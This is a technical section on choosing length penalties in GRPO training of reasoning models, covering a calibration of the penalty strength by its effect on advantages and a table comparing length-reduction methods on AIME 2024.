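### Choosing a penalty by its effect on advantages

The penalty's coefficient, λ, is a poor guide to its effect. *APR* (2026) points out that when every answer in a group is correct, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ, so 0.001 has the same effect as 0.5. The same division can magnify a trivial difference in length between two wrong answers, so *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) recommends applying the length penalty only to correct answers.

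*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, whose chat results appeared earlier alongside the token penalty that raised overconfidence, sets the penalty's strength by looking at advantages directly. The method multiplies each reward by

1 / (1 + α × length / group's average length)

The researchers test several values of α in a short calibration phase at the start of training. For each group, they check whether an answer with the highest reward and average length would still have an advantage of at least zero. They keep the largest α that meets this condition in at least 99.9% of groups. This gave 0.33 for mathematics and 0.00133 for chat, a difference of about 250-fold that would be hard to predict from the formula.

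The test protects only a typical good answer. The researchers prove that full protection is impossible when nearly all attempts are correct, because the advantages must sum to zero and some correct answer must be the longest. With α = 0.33, a correct answer twice the average length gets a negative advantage once about 80% of the group is correct, if the other correct answers are of average length. In an all-correct group, even the typical answer fails the test, so the researchers discard those groups.

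The table compares three repairs on AIME 2024. All three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, but the model's starting accuracy varies because the researchers tested it under different settings.

| Repair | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage clipping (Tan and colleagues) | 49.6% | 52.7% | −38% |
| DLER, own test (Liu and colleagues) | 55.4% | 55.6% | −76% |
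| DLER, retested in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* | 52.4% | 49.5% | −75% |
| Calibrated penalty (*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*) | 52.4% | 60.1% | −40% |

The calibrated penalty had the best accuracy and also beat ordinary GRPO, which reached 57.1% in the same tests. In its own tests, advantage clipping scored below GRPO's 55.0%. DLER cut length by far the most, and the retest suggests that this lowered its accuracy on the hardest problems. In that retest it also lost nearly 4 points on AIME 2025 but gained slightly on two easier benchmarks. We can't attribute the calibrated penalty's lead to calibration alone, because the method also differs in its formula and in how strongly it shortens answers. When the researchers raised α to 1, answers became much shorter and most of the accuracy gain disappeared.

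A similar check would have exposed the fault in the Metis-1.6 reward before training. It needs only the group size and the three reward values, and it shows that a correct answer one token over the median gets a negative advantage when 11 of 16 attempts are correct. If long correct answers had earned 0.9 instead of 0.5, their advantage would have stayed positive up to 15 correct attempts, and discarding all-correct groups would have removed the remaining case. The check has to cover the success rates the policy will reach late in training, because the original reward passes when only 8 of 16 attempts are correct.
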